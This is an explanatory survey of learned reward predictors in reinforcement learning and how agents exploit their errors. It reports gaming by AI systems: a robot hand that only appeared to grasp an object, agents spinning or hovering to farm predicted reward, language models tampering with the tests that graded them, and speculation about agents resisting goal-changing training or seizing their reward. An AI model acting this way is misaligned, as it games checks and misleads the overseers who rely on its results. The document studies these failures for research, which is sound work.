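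The Dreamer agents instead use imagined futures for practice. DreamerV3 imagines sequences of about 15 steps, scores them with its reward predictor, and trains its policy on the results. When it plays, the policy picks actions without any search. DreamerV3 was the first agent to mine diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human demonstrations. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) describe its successor, Dreamer 4, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Dreamer 4 replaced the earlier networks with a large transformer and trained without interacting with the real game. It learned the world model and the reward predictor from recorded human play, then practised entirely inside the world model, where every reward was a prediction. It reached diamonds in only 0.7% of its test episodes, but the task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

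### Helping an agent that has another reward

Some environments provide rewards so rarely that the agent learns slowly. A reward predictor can help even if the agent never uses its predictions.

*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) introduced UNREAL, an agent with an extra output that predicts from three frames whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. The output shares its convolutional layers with the policy. To predict rewards, those layers have to detect the objects that lead to rewards, and the policy can then use the same features. Half of the training examples for this output contain a reward. As an earlier section explained, balancing the data like this inflates the predictions when rewards are uncertain, but this doesn't matter here because UNREAL doesn't use the predictions to choose actions. On a set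 of three-dimensional mazes, UNREAL learned about ten times as fast as the same agent without extra tasks. It also had two other extra tasks, so reward prediction accounts for only part of the speedup.

In *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021) first trained a small convolutional reward predictor on 10,000 steps of random movement in a two-room grid world, then gave its internal features to a new agent as input. They also tried adding the predictor's output to the agent's reward. A bonus like this can make waiting near the goal more rewarding than reaching it. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the predictor outputs 0.9 on the square next to it. An agent that receives this output as a bonus at every step can stand on that square forever and collect 0.9 each time, for a discounted total of 90 with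 a discount factor of 0.99.

The standard solution is potential-based shaping, which Krack and colleagues also used with Rewarding DINO. The bonus is the discounted change in a function φ, called the potential:

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s).

Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = γᵀφ(last state) − φ(first state).

If φ is 0 at the end of every episode, only −φ(first state) remains. No policy can change its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same. For example, suppose γ is 0.9 and the potentials along a route are 0, 0.4 and 0.7, followed by 0 at the end. The bonuses are 0.36, 0.23 and −0.70, and their discounted total is 0.36 + 0.207 − 0.567 = 0, which equals −φ(first state). The agent gets positive bonuses early on for heading the right way, and the negative bonus at the end cancels them. The agent also no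 longer gains by standing next to the goal. If γ is 0.99 and the potential there is 0.9, each step spent there earns 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping of this form leaves the optimal policies unchanged. They also proved a converse, restated by Hlynsson and Wiskott, that any bonus without this form makes the wrong policy optimal in some environment. The first result means that if r̂ serves only as φ, its errors can slow the agent's learning or misdirect its exploration, but they can't change which behaviour is best. The environment must still supply a true reward as well.

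In Hlynsson and Wiskott's experiments, the features helped more reliably than the shaping. In the two-room world, agents with the pretrained features learned fastest, while shaping with the same predictor slowed one of the two algorithms. Shaping hurt that algorithm again in a small room with a strip of lava. It clearly helped only in the largest world, which had four rooms and a random goal. Hlynsson and Wiskott also trained a predictor on rewards smoothed backwards over the 64 steps before the goal. This predictor gave high scores to some corners without a goal, which they suspect distracted the agent.

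### When the world looks different

A policy trained in simulation often fails when the lighting, background or camera changes, and the real world provides no reward for retraining it. In *Adapting Image-based RL Policies via Predicted Rewards*, Wang, Fang and Hager (2024) propose training a reward predictor alongside the policy while the true reward is available. In the new surroundings, they freeze the predictor and continue training the policy on the predicted reward r̂.

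This sounds circular, since the change in appearance affects the predictor too. But it affects the two networks differently. A policy's mistakes accumulate, because one wrong movement puts the robot in an unfamiliar position where the next mistake is more likely. The predictor scores each image separately. On a simulated walking robot, Wang and colleagues found that a new background added noise to the predictions and compressed their range, so that r̂ was roughly kr + b, with k positive. A change of scale and offset like this leaves the best policy the same, at least when all episodes have the same length. (Their algorithm also rewards random actions, and that bonus counts for relatively more when k is small.)

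They tested six simulated tasks, each with easy and hard sets of video backgrounds, and their method had the best average score in 10 of the 12 cases. The biggest gain was in balancing a pole against hard backgrounds, where the score rose from 303 to 860. On the hard version of a running task, the score fell from 171 to 154, probably because the predictions had become too inaccurate to help. In a second benchmark, which also changes colours and camera angles, the gain was largest at fairly strong distortion (about 70%) and shrank at the strongest, where the predictor was also failing. On a real robot arm that had to reach a red disc, the success rate rose from 52% to 68%.

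### Following the gradient

Training normally uses the gradient of the predicted reward, r̂, with respect to the network's weights. The same calculation also gives the gradient with respect to each pixel, which shows how to change an image to increase r̂. Repeating small changes in that direction produces an image with a very high predicted reward, without any agent or game.

Such an image need not show anything good. The Atari network has 28,224 inputs. Suppose r̂ changes by 0.001 per unit of brightness for each of them (an invented but modest figure). A person would not notice if every input changed by 0.01, but if each changed in whichever direction raises r̂, r̂ would rise by about 28,224 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.28. With outputs normalised to a standard deviation of 0.05, that is more than five standard deviations.

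Developers of image generators use a version of this for training. ReFL and DRaFT, two such methods, pass the gradient from the score back through the image and into the generator's weights:

∂r̂/∂weights = ∂r̂/∂image × ∂image/∂weights.

Reinforcement learning needs only the predictor's score. The generator produces several images, the predictor scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The gradient method gets a direction for every pixel, which is much more informative than one score per image, but equally informative about the predictor's mistakes. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier researchers who suspected that gradient methods are more prone to exploiting the predictor for this reason. Reinforcement learning can also go wrong. Hong and colleagues used it to train an image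 generator under four reward settings, and all four produced bent objects and duplicated limbs. They didn't test a gradient method, so their experiments can't show which approach is worse.

An agent in a game usually can't be trained by passing gradients from the predicted reward back to its actions, because the game provides no way to calculate how the next screen would change if the action were slightly different. A learned world model makes that calculation possible. The first Dreamer agent trained its policy by passing gradients back through futures predicted by its world model, though DreamerV3 went back to a policy gradient.

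### Does the agent want the reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Alex Turner, 2022) argues that an agent trained on r̂ usually doesn't want r̂ to be high. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably picks reward without the task over the task without reward. A rubbish-collecting robot that optimised reward would rather press its own reward button than put rubbish in a bin when the button was disconnected and doing so earned no reward. Turner doesn't expect training to produce many such agents.

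Turner argues that a reward update strengthens the computations that led to the reward. When a trainer presses the reward button because the robot has binned some rubbish, the update strengthens the computations for recognising, gripping and carrying rubbish. The robot may later learn that the button exists and what it does, but training has never strengthened a decision made for the sake of the button, so the robot has no motive to press it. Turner concludes that reward is better understood as a tool that shapes the agent than as a statement of what is good.

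Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching the goal and reaching red things equally. He adds that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, yet people don't spend their lives trying to maximise that. Theorems showing that some algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward assume that the agent explores everything, but a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

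Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 Atari paper, disagreed in the comments on Turner's essay. He argued that if a system understands its situation well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will outperform a policy of trying to do the task, so training should gradually favour the first. He also thought people were weak evidence, because human brains do much more than search for reward. Steve Byrnes took a middle position. He argued that reward and task success occur together early in training, so an agent might come to want either or both. An agent that wants task success and understands how training works might then avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Byrnes would have written that agents "won't necessarily" maximise reward. Christiano replied that this works only if the reward matches the task perfectly in practice, which he considered an extremely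 strong condition.

Lukas Finnveden made the related point that an agent trained on people's ratings can almost always get a slightly higher reward by working out which action people will rate highest. Byrnes answered that this advantage may not determine which policy the agent learns, since other factors in training, such as penalties on large weights, can favour a different one.

Finnveden's objection matters a great deal for reward predictors, because r̂ departs from the true objective by small amounts almost everywhere. A policy can therefore nearly always gain by fitting r̂ more closely than the task, but it can do this without any concept of reward. If a certain pose gets a high score, the updates will strengthen the habit of striking that pose, just as they strengthen the habit of picking up rubbish. An agent with such habits and an agent that wants reward would both exploit the predictor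 during training. In a new situation, the first would repeat the old trick, while the second would look for a new one.

The same distinction is behind a later dispute. By 2025, language models that solve programming problems often tampered with the tests that graded them, and many readers took this as proof that Turner was wrong. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he replied that his essay had never been about agents gaming a specification, although he admitted he had almost conceded the point. One commenter on the later essay suggested that such models increasingly want to "solve the task", and that what they treat as the task is closer to what gets rewarded than to what people intended. The commenter doubted that OpenAI's model o3 would seize control of its own reward if it could, but thought the trend could become dangerous for similar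 reasons if it continued.

### Planners are different

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods without a world model, such as PPO. The limit makes sense because his argument depends on reward being absent when the agent acts. A policy trained by PPO turns images into button probabilities, so deleting the reward predictor after training would not change its actions. A planner, by contrast, calculates r̂ for the futures it is considering and picks the one with the highest total. We can say that it maximises predicted reward without any theory about its motives, because the program does so explicitly.

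A simple test separates the cases. Replace the predictor after training and see what happens to the agent's next action.

| How the agent uses r̂ | What determines its next action | Effect of replacing the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Learned probabilities | None until it trains again |
| Q-learning | Value estimates built from the old r̂ | None until it trains again |
| Practice in a world model (DreamerV3) | Learned probabilities | None until it practises again |
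| Best single action (Moses and colleagues) | r̂ for each candidate, with corrections | Immediate |
| Tree search (MuZero) | r̂ along imagined futures, learned values and learned habits | Immediate but partial |

MuZero is a mixed case because its search adds up predicted rewards but also relies on past training for the value at the end of each branch and for the policy that determines which branches it explores first. The outcome depends more on the current r̂ as the search gets deeper.

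A policy trained by trial and error can only learn to exploit an error in r̂ if it encounters that error during training, but a planner with a good world model can, while choosing its next move, find an error it has never encountered.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

An experiment with CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, shows that a policy can fail to seek the reward it was trained on. The agent earns a reward only for touching a coin, which is normally at the far right of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with PPO on the normal game and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

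The agent was correctly rewarded only for getting the coin, and a perfect reward predictor would have given exactly the same values. But in every training level, going right and getting the coin led to the same place, so an agent pursuing either goal would have received the same reward. This is the same ambiguity as in Turner's example of the red goal, and it is evidence for his claim that a policy need not pursue the reward that trained it. The failure was in the last link of the chain from the first section, between the predicted reward and the learned behaviour. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the problem much less common.

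A planner with the true reward function and an accurate model of the game would have turned back for the coin, but one with a learned reward predictor might not have. If the predictor had trained on the same levels, every rewarded image would have shown both a coin and the wall at the end of the level, so a network could have fitted the labels equally well by detecting either one.

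## Where does a predicted reward depart from the true objective?

A reward predictor can be wrong before any agent trains on it, as when it rewards the wall in CoinRun instead of the coin. Errors like this have several causes.

Ibarz and colleagues separated some of the causes by comparing predictors trained on simulated and human labels. They summed predicted and true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps and plotted one against the other. A perfect predictor would give a straight line, though its slope and intercept could vary because the scale and offset of r̂ are arbitrary. With simulated labels, the plots for most games came reasonably close to a straight line. Human labels contain random mistakes and reflect a different idea of what is good, so the researchers corrupted some simulated labels to see how much harm mistakes do on their own.

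Other causes of the gap between predicted reward and true objective exist no matter who supplies the labels. Researchers usually check a predictor by measuring its error on held-out labels, but this misses most of these causes.

| Cause | Example | Does held-out error reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The judge wants something else | Punishing deaths that the score ignores | No, the held-out labels have the same bias |
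| The label omits information | 10 against 100 gives the same answer as 10 against 11 | Rarely, the held-out labels omit it too |
| The judge makes random mistakes | Pressing the wrong key | The error rises, but this doesn't show what the network learned |
| The image omits information | A robot hand hides the gap behind it | Only if the labels depend on what is hidden |
| The network learns the wrong feature | Colour instead of size | Not if the two also go together in the held-out data |
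| The training images cover too little | An arm spinning faster than in any recording | No, the held-out images come from the same source |

### Judges who want something else

In Montezuma's Revenge, the game score doesn't penalise deaths, but the human judge did. The resulting agent was passive, presumably because a character that stays put rarely dies. In Pong and Breakout, the judge cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. An agent could then sometimes gain by missing the ball, because play restarts with an easy hit.

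Judges also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues found that this preference created "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

Wanting the character to survive is a reasonable preference, even though the experimenters treated the game score as the true objective. But presumably no judge wanted a passive agent or a dropped ball, so the labels also failed to produce what the judges themselves wanted. Judging by something other than the score can also help. Human labels beat simulated ones in BeamRider, probably because the judge rewarded useful steps towards a high score.

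### Ends mixed with means

Rewarding useful steps can go badly wrong even when the reward for them is small. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show this with an example that has only three states:

- The common state pays 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step.
- The middle state costs 1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
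- The goal pays a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state.

With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a round trip lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, so the true reward per step is (100 − 1)/102 = 0.97. Suppose the predictor is right in every state except the middle one, where it outputs 5 instead of −1 because that state leads to the goal.

| Behaviour | True reward per step | Predicted reward per step |
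|---|---|---|
| Keep making round trips | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay in the middle state | −1 | 5 |

The agent that maximises predicted reward stays in the middle state forever, which is the worst possible behaviour under the true reward. Marklund and colleagues describe the error as a mixture,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV,

where V is the value function and β is the degree of confusion. With the numbers above, a β of just over 0.02 is enough to make staying look best.

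The environment is this sensitive because the agent can't reach the highly rewarded state often, but can return as often as it likes to a state that is valuable only for what it leads to. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, whose patients practise resisting a compulsion for longer and longer periods. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward. If the predictor rewards each short period of resistance, the therapist collects the most predicted reward by asking for short periods indefinitely.

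The confusion can come straight from the comparisons. The standard loss assumes that a judge adds up the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that the judge also counts the prospects at the end of the clip, so that the choice depends on

r₀ + r₁ + … + V(final state).

Two one-step clips that start in the same state differ only in where they end, and the judge's choice between them depends only on the value of the two end states. The network is trained to fit that choice as if it reflected reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of this kind that link all the states, the predicted reward r̂ becomes the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, r̂ becomes a mixture of reward and value. Instructions to the judges may not prevent this. Ibarz and colleagues told their judges to consider only the outcome visible in the clip, but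 the judges still shaped the reward.

The proof of severe failure covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to be much more common but concede that a real predictor is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. Their real case is a Montezuma's Revenge agent from the 2018 experiments. The predicted reward was high while the agent climbed a ladder on the way to a key, and the agent stayed on the top rung.

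This fits their account of what the predictor rewarded, but the reward on the ladder probably didn't come from a judge's foresight. The predictors in those tests came from the best of several runs, and only one run used human labels, so the labels were almost certainly simulated. The simulated judge counts only the points scored within a clip. The form of the label is a likely cause instead.

### What a comparison leaves out

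A comparison records which clip is better, but not by how much or which moment made it better. Suppose a game has small events worth 10 points and large ones worth 100, and the network predicts rewards of 1 and 2. It ranks every pair of single events correctly. But an agent choosing between five small events and one large one would pick the small events, because their predicted total is 5 against 2, although the true totals are 50 and 100. Random pairs of short clips may never reveal the mistake. The Seaquest predictor came to undervalue rescuing divers in this way.

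Timing errors arise because the label applies to the clip's total. Suppose a game awards a point at one step and the network predicts it five steps early, while the player is still approaching. Of the 30 possible 25-step clips that contain at least one of those two steps, 20 contain both, so their predicted totals are correct. Only the other ten have wrong totals that could reveal the error. If the prediction is one step early, only 2 of 26 clips do.

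If the predictor gives a reward too early, the total over a whole game is still right as long as the approach leads to the point. Ibarz and colleagues did find better agreement over 1,000 steps than over 25. But an agent that can approach, withdraw and approach again can keep collecting the predicted reward without scoring. Ibarz and colleagues blame this kind of imprecision for some of the loopholes that their agents later exploited. In Private Eye, the agent sometimes jumped at a suspect and missed, which suggests to Marklund and colleagues that the predictor rewarded almost catching him. They treat this as separate from confusing means with ends, though a reward given too early can produce the same behaviour as a judge who rewards actions for what they are expected to lead to.

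Lost detail doesn't always matter. In Q\*bert, the predictor trained on human labels couldn't distinguish covering one tile from covering two over 25 steps, but over long stretches it agreed with the score about as well as the predictor trained on simulated labels. In Enduro, the score rises continuously with speed, so the simulated labels favour one clip over another even when they differ by a single point. The network mostly failed to learn these preferences, and its loss was more than four times the lowest possible, apparently the worst fit of the nine games. But it did learn that crashes are bad, its predictions followed the score closely, and the agent played well. The loss on the labels, whether high or low, is therefore not conclusive evidence of how well a predictor follows the true objective.

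### Random mistakes

Ibarz and colleagues made the simulated judge err at rates like the 5% to 10% they had measured in people. Performance fell little in most games but significantly in Montezuma's Revenge. Labelling mistakes therefore explain part of that game's poor result with human labels, and the human judge's dislike of deaths explains another part.

The difference plausibly arises because Montezuma's Revenge has so few rewards. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs contain a real difference, the rest are ties, and the judge gets 10% of each group wrong. If every mistaken tie becomes a preference, the labels include 45 correct preferences, 5 reversed ones and 95 false ones from ties. In a game with few ties, correct preferences would outnumber false ones by about nine to one.

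The false preferences are random, so they would cancel out with enough labels, though a few thousand may not be enough. More labels can't correct a bias that all the judges share.

Judges' mistakes also make large differences in reward look smaller. If a judge reverses 10% of all answers, even a far better clip wins only 90% of the time. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, the predicted totals then differ by ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, however large the true gap is. The 2017 loss reduces this effect by allowing for random answers.

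### What the image doesn't show

People who judge behaviour from video can mistake the appearance of success for success. OpenAI's blog post about the 2017 experiments, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The judges approved, and the predictor learned to reward the pose.

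That predictor did well by the usual measures because it matched the judges' answers, and the judges honestly reported what they saw. More labels from the same camera would have repeated the error. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

In other cases the labels are right but the network lacks the information they were based on. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. Their networks receive a list of measurements rather than images, so the researchers could remove one item at a time. When they removed the food's location, the agent trained on predicted reward brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with 97% when the predictor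 had that information.

An agent trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of attempts, even though it couldn't observe the food either. The true reward depends on the food, so this agent could learn by trial and error which movements avoid spills. A reward predictor without information about the food can't provide that feedback. An image can therefore contain enough information for choosing actions but too little for predicting reward.

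This error was visible before any agent was trained. Tien and colleagues measured the distance between predicted and true reward with EPIC, a metric that is 0 when two reward functions are equivalent. On states like those in the training data, the distance was 0.68 without the food information and 0.17 with it.

### The wrong feature

A reward predictor can have all the information it needs and still rely on the wrong part of it. Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, because the network relies on something that correlates with the reward without causing it. In the three main tasks they tested, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target (Reacher), and a robot has to bring food to a person's mouth (Feeding) or scratch a particular spot on a person's arm (Itch Scratching).

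The researchers made the conditions favourable. A program labelled every pair without error according to the true reward, and the network received all the measurements it needed. To get behaviour of varying quality, they replaced between none and all of a trained expert's actions with random ones. They compared every pair among 324 recordings, which gave 52,326 labels, and tested the predictor on 1,770 pairs from 60 other recordings. They then trained one agent on the predicted reward and another on the true reward.

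| Task | Predictor's test accuracy | Success, trained on predicted reward | Success, trained on true reward | Predicted reward of the two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

(The Feeding result is lower here than the 97% in the hidden-food test, although the predictor had the food information both times, so the outcome also depends on the details of the set-up.)

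The last column rules out the explanation that the reinforcement learning simply failed. If it had, the agent trained on predicted reward would have a low predicted reward. Instead, the predictor scored that agent's bad behaviour above the competent agent's good behaviour in every task.

In Feeding, the network learned to score the spoon by how far back it was instead of by its distance from the mouth. Let x be the spoon's position in centimetres relative to the mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. If we ignore the other parts of the reward, the true reward is −|x|. In almost all the recordings, the spoon approaches from the front, where −|x| equals x, so a network that outputs x is right about nearly all of them. If the spoon is 15 cm behind the mouth, the true reward is −15 and the predicted reward is +15. The trained agent moved the spoon towards the back of the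 person's head.

In Reacher, the true reward depends on the distance to the target and the force applied. The network also received the arm's joint angles, its angular velocities and the target's coordinates, which Tien and colleagues call distractors. The main problem came from angular velocity. Fast movement happened to correlate slightly with high reward in the training data, so the network learned to reward it, and the agent folded its arm and spun.

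Removing the distractors improved Reacher drastically, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. Removing them didn't help in Feeding, because position relative to the mouth is a legitimate part of the reward, but the network used it in the wrong way. Itch Scratching still failed with no distractors and more data. It improved greatly only when the researchers supplied a ready-made signal for whether a scratch had happened. A scratch depends on contact, force and movement since the last contact, and simpler correlations were apparently easier for the network to learn than that combination.

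Larger networks didn't reliably help. In one comparison, a larger network was closer to the true reward on the training states (an EPIC distance of 0.21 against 0.23) but further from it on the states that the trained agent visited (0.71 against 0.60). Label noise also led to far worse agents than a perfect judge's labels did, even though it didn't lower the predictors' test accuracy. The noise came from a simulated judge that chose according to the Bradley–Terry model and so mislabelled under 3% of pairs. In Atari, by contrast, labelling mistakes did little harm in most games. One difference is that the Atari predictors kept receiving new labels as the agent learned.

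This failure doesn't always occur. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a predictor trained on the largest dataset correctly ranked the competent agent above the one trained on predicted reward. HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network receives as an input.

### Why held-out data doesn't help

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give an example. A person who wants a robot to pick up a large box always sees a large red box and a small blue one, and always prefers the large one. One network could learn "large is good" and another "red is good", and both would fit every label.

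If the held-out pairs come from the same source, they also contain only large red boxes and small blue ones. The two networks then give the same answer for every held-out pair, so they have the same held-out accuracy and can have the same loss. Adding more pairs of this kind would not distinguish the networks, but a single pair with a large blue box and a small red one would.

An imperfect correlation leaves some evidence that the network learned the wrong rule, but noisy labels can hide it. Suppose size is the correct rule, the colour rule picks the better clip in 90% of pairs, and the judge mislabels 10% of pairs at random. The size rule agrees with the labels 90% of the time, and the colour rule agrees 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Someone who sees only the 82% can't tell whether the network learned colour or learned size from a judge who errs 18% of the time.

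Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid worlds to study the problem. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water is a good sign of success, although stopping anywhere would calm it. The other three worlds have a coincidence in 90% of the training levels, such as the key being yellow, and remove that coincidence in testing.

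Results with the standard method depended heavily on chance. In a water world with lava, the average return over five runs was 8.70, with a standard deviation of 12.83. Chen and colleagues explain that the result depended mainly on how many runs learned to reward the coincidence. Training several predictors from different random starts can therefore reveal an ambiguity that a single held-out score would not show, provided the predictors don't all resolve it the same way.

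Hwang and colleagues studied the same problem in images. They trained a convolutional network on simulated robot scenes in which colour always went with size, then tested it on scenes with the colours swapped. Across their tests under such shifts, adding a short stated reason to each comparison raised reward accuracy by up to 1.5 times, which suggests that networks trained on choices alone had relied on the wrong cue. Experimenters hid the score in Atari games to guard against the same problem, but they knew in advance which feature to remove.

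Language reward models have the same weakness. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trained one to pick the odd item out of five foods, where the other four always came from one category, such as fruit. On new categories it often did no better than chance, probably because it had learned to pick whatever wasn't fruit. According to *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), response length and writing style can mislead language reward models in a similar way.

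### Images unlike the training data

The training loss is computed only on the training images, so nothing in it makes r̂ low, or close to average, on an image that resembles none of them. Even a penalty on large outputs applies only to images in the data.

A network built from leaky ReLU units is piecewise linear, so along a straight line through the space of inputs, r̂ changes at a constant rate until the input to some unit crosses zero. After the last crossing, the rate stays constant. If r̂ was rising at the edge of the training data, it may keep rising beyond it.

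In Reacher, for example, the predictor correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data, but scored a folded arm higher than a successful reach when the folded arm was spinning very fast. This happened because the predictor gave angular velocity a slight positive weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that r̂ rises by 0.01 for each unit of velocity. At training speeds of up to 10, velocity adds at most 0.1, which hardly affects the ranking of two recordings. At a speed of 300, it adds 3, which outweighs everything else.

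Each pixel lies between 0 and 1, but an image can still contain familiar features in unfamiliar amounts. If a network learned from frames with at most one explosion, and each explosion adds to r̂, a frame with five could score far above anything in the training data. A sigmoid keeps the output below 1 but doesn't prevent confident predictions on unfamiliar images. If the logit z reaches 10 on such an image, a success classifier outputs 0.99995.

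The network can also predict too high a reward for an image in which it recognises nothing. If few filters respond, r̂ depends mostly on the network's biases and may be close to the average. An average prediction is still higher than the one for a state the network correctly recognises as bad, so the unfamiliar state looks better than the bad one.

Even thousands of labels can leave much of a task poorly covered. Contractors worked at uneven rates in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, who suspected that this concentrated the labels in narrow parts of the game. Their Enduro agent learned to keep level with other cars but had trouble when the background changed, and they don't establish whether the predictor or the policy caused this. Labels collected only at the start of training cover only the agent's early, unskilled play, so the predictor captures just part of the true reward.

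One way to find such gaps is to compare different reward functions that fit the same labels. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) did this for Atari games in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. They trained a network to compress the game into a small set of features, then used ranked demonstrations to sample 100,000 plausible reward functions over those features. The sampling took five minutes on a laptop. If the samples disagree widely about how good a policy is, the labels don't determine its value, and a high average prediction is not a reliable sign that the policy is good. But all the samples use the same features, so if those features leave out something that matters, the samples can agree closely and still be wrong.

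## What happens when an agent optimises an imperfect predictor?

A predictor's errors would matter less if an agent came across them at random. But training makes a behaviour more common when its predicted reward is high, and one reason for a high predicted reward is that the predictor overrates the behaviour. Three things can then happen to the true score:

- It collapses while the predicted reward keeps rising.
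- It stalls well below what the agent could reach.
- It rises, but a particular kind of failure becomes more common too.

Anyone who measures the true score will notice a collapse. A stall is easier to misread, because a hard task or a weak learning algorithm can also cause one. The last case is the hardest to notice, because the predicted reward and the true score both improve.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

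Choosing the behaviour with the highest predicted reward is enough to favour behaviours that the predictor overrates. Suppose the predicted reward is the true reward plus an error, and the two vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. If an agent tries 1,000 behaviours and keeps the one with the highest prediction, that prediction will be about 4.6 on average. Half of that is true reward and half is error, even though the average error over all 1,000 behaviours is zero.

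The agent still gains in this example, because a true reward of 2.3 is far above average, although choosing by the true reward would have given 3.2. For the true reward to fall, the predictor's errors have to be worse where the search leads. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is common. Early in training, a high predicted reward usually goes with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that were rare in the predictor's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. The Reacher arm that spun faster than in any recording is an example.

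### A formula for the new behaviour

Developers often limit this search by penalising the policy for moving away from its initial behaviour. Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the initial policy produces a particular episode τ, and let r̂(τ) be the total predicted reward for that episode. The new policy π maximises

average r̂ − β × KL(π, π₀),

where KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(τ) ln(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0 when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. The solution is

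π(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r̂(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, call the solution π\* and substitute it into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β × KL(π, π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π\*.

This kind of optimisation therefore reweights the episodes the policy already produces. If one episode's predicted reward is higher than another's by β, its odds relative to the other increase by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A smaller β weakens the penalty, so the optimisation is stronger.

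Suppose a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. It succeeds with probability 0.17, opens the wrong drawer with probability 0.14, and otherwise achieves very little. The predictor gives these outcomes 0.8, 0.75 and 0.3. With β = 0.25, the weights are

- success: 0.17 × exp(3.2) = 4.17
- wrong drawer: 0.14 × exp(3.0) = 2.81
- other failure: 0.69 × exp(1.2) = 2.29

Dividing by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. The probabilities of success and of the wrong behaviour have both more than doubled, even though the predictor ranks the three outcomes correctly.

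The table continues the example with stronger optimisation. In its last two columns, the drawer scores are swapped, so the wrong drawer gets 0.8 and success gets 0.75.

| β | Success | Wrong drawer | Success (scores swapped) | Wrong drawer (scores swapped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
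| 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Under gentle optimisation, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average predicted reward is above the policy's average across all outcomes. That average starts at 0.45 here, so opening either drawer becomes more common at first. The average then rises as the low-scoring failures disappear. With the original scores, opening the wrong drawer becomes less common once the average passes 0.75. With the swapped scores, success increases at first because it replaces many lower-scoring failures, then decreases as the policy opens the wrong drawer more often.

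The formula can only change how often the policy does things it already does, while real training can also produce new behaviour.

### Collapse and stalling in Atari

An early example of a stall comes from a 2017 test in which Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout. The Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

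Christiano and colleagues attribute this failure to the labels, which covered only early play. Human error can't be the cause, because a simulated judge supplied the labels in this test. A beginner at Pong loses nearly every point, so the early clips would contain many examples of conceding a point and few of winning one. This may be why the agent learned only to defend, which led to endless rallies that were better than losing but left the score at zero.

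Ibarz and colleagues tested much better predictors in 2018. For each of their nine games, they took the predictor from the most successful run, stopped updating it, and trained an agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. These agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose predictor kept learning from new labels, even though having a finished predictor from the start should have made learning easier.

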